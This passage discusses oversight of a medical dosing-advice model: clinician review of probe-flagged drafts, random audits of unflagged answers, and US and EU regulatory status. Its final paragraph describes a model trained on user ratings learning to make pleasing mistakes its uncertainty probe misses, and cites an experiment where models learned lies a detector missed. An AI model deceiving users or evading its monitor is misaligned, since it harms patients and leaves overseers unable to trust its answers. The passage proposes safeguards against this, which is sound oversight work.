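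The clinicians should read the question and write down their own answer before they see the model's draft. An exact score would add little, since every draft in the queue has already been flagged as uncertain. The service should also send them a random 100 of the unflagged dosing answers each day, after they have gone out to users, and contact the user if an answer was wrong. About 1.2% of unflagged answers are wrong, so 60 days of checks should find around 70 errors that the probe missed. This takes another five hours of clinicians' time a day, but without these checks the service can't tell whether the probe is deteriorating.

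A separate monitoring probe can score all 10,000 answers, with only the developer seeing the results. In the United States, the part of the service that advises the public would count as a medical device, but the tool for clinicians might not if clinicians can review the basis of each draft without time pressure. In the EU, if the service is a medical device covered by the high-risk rules, its provider would need to supply the accuracy information and oversight measures from August 2028.

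If the developer trains on the queue's results, there is another danger. Clinicians would judge the flagged answers and users would judge the rest, so a medical model could learn to make mistakes that please users and that the probe doesn't flag. In Cundy and Gleave's similar experiment, some models learned to tell the lies that the detector missed. The service can avoid this danger by training only on clinicians' verdicts for answers chosen at random from all answers, and by leaving users' ratings of medical answers out of training.
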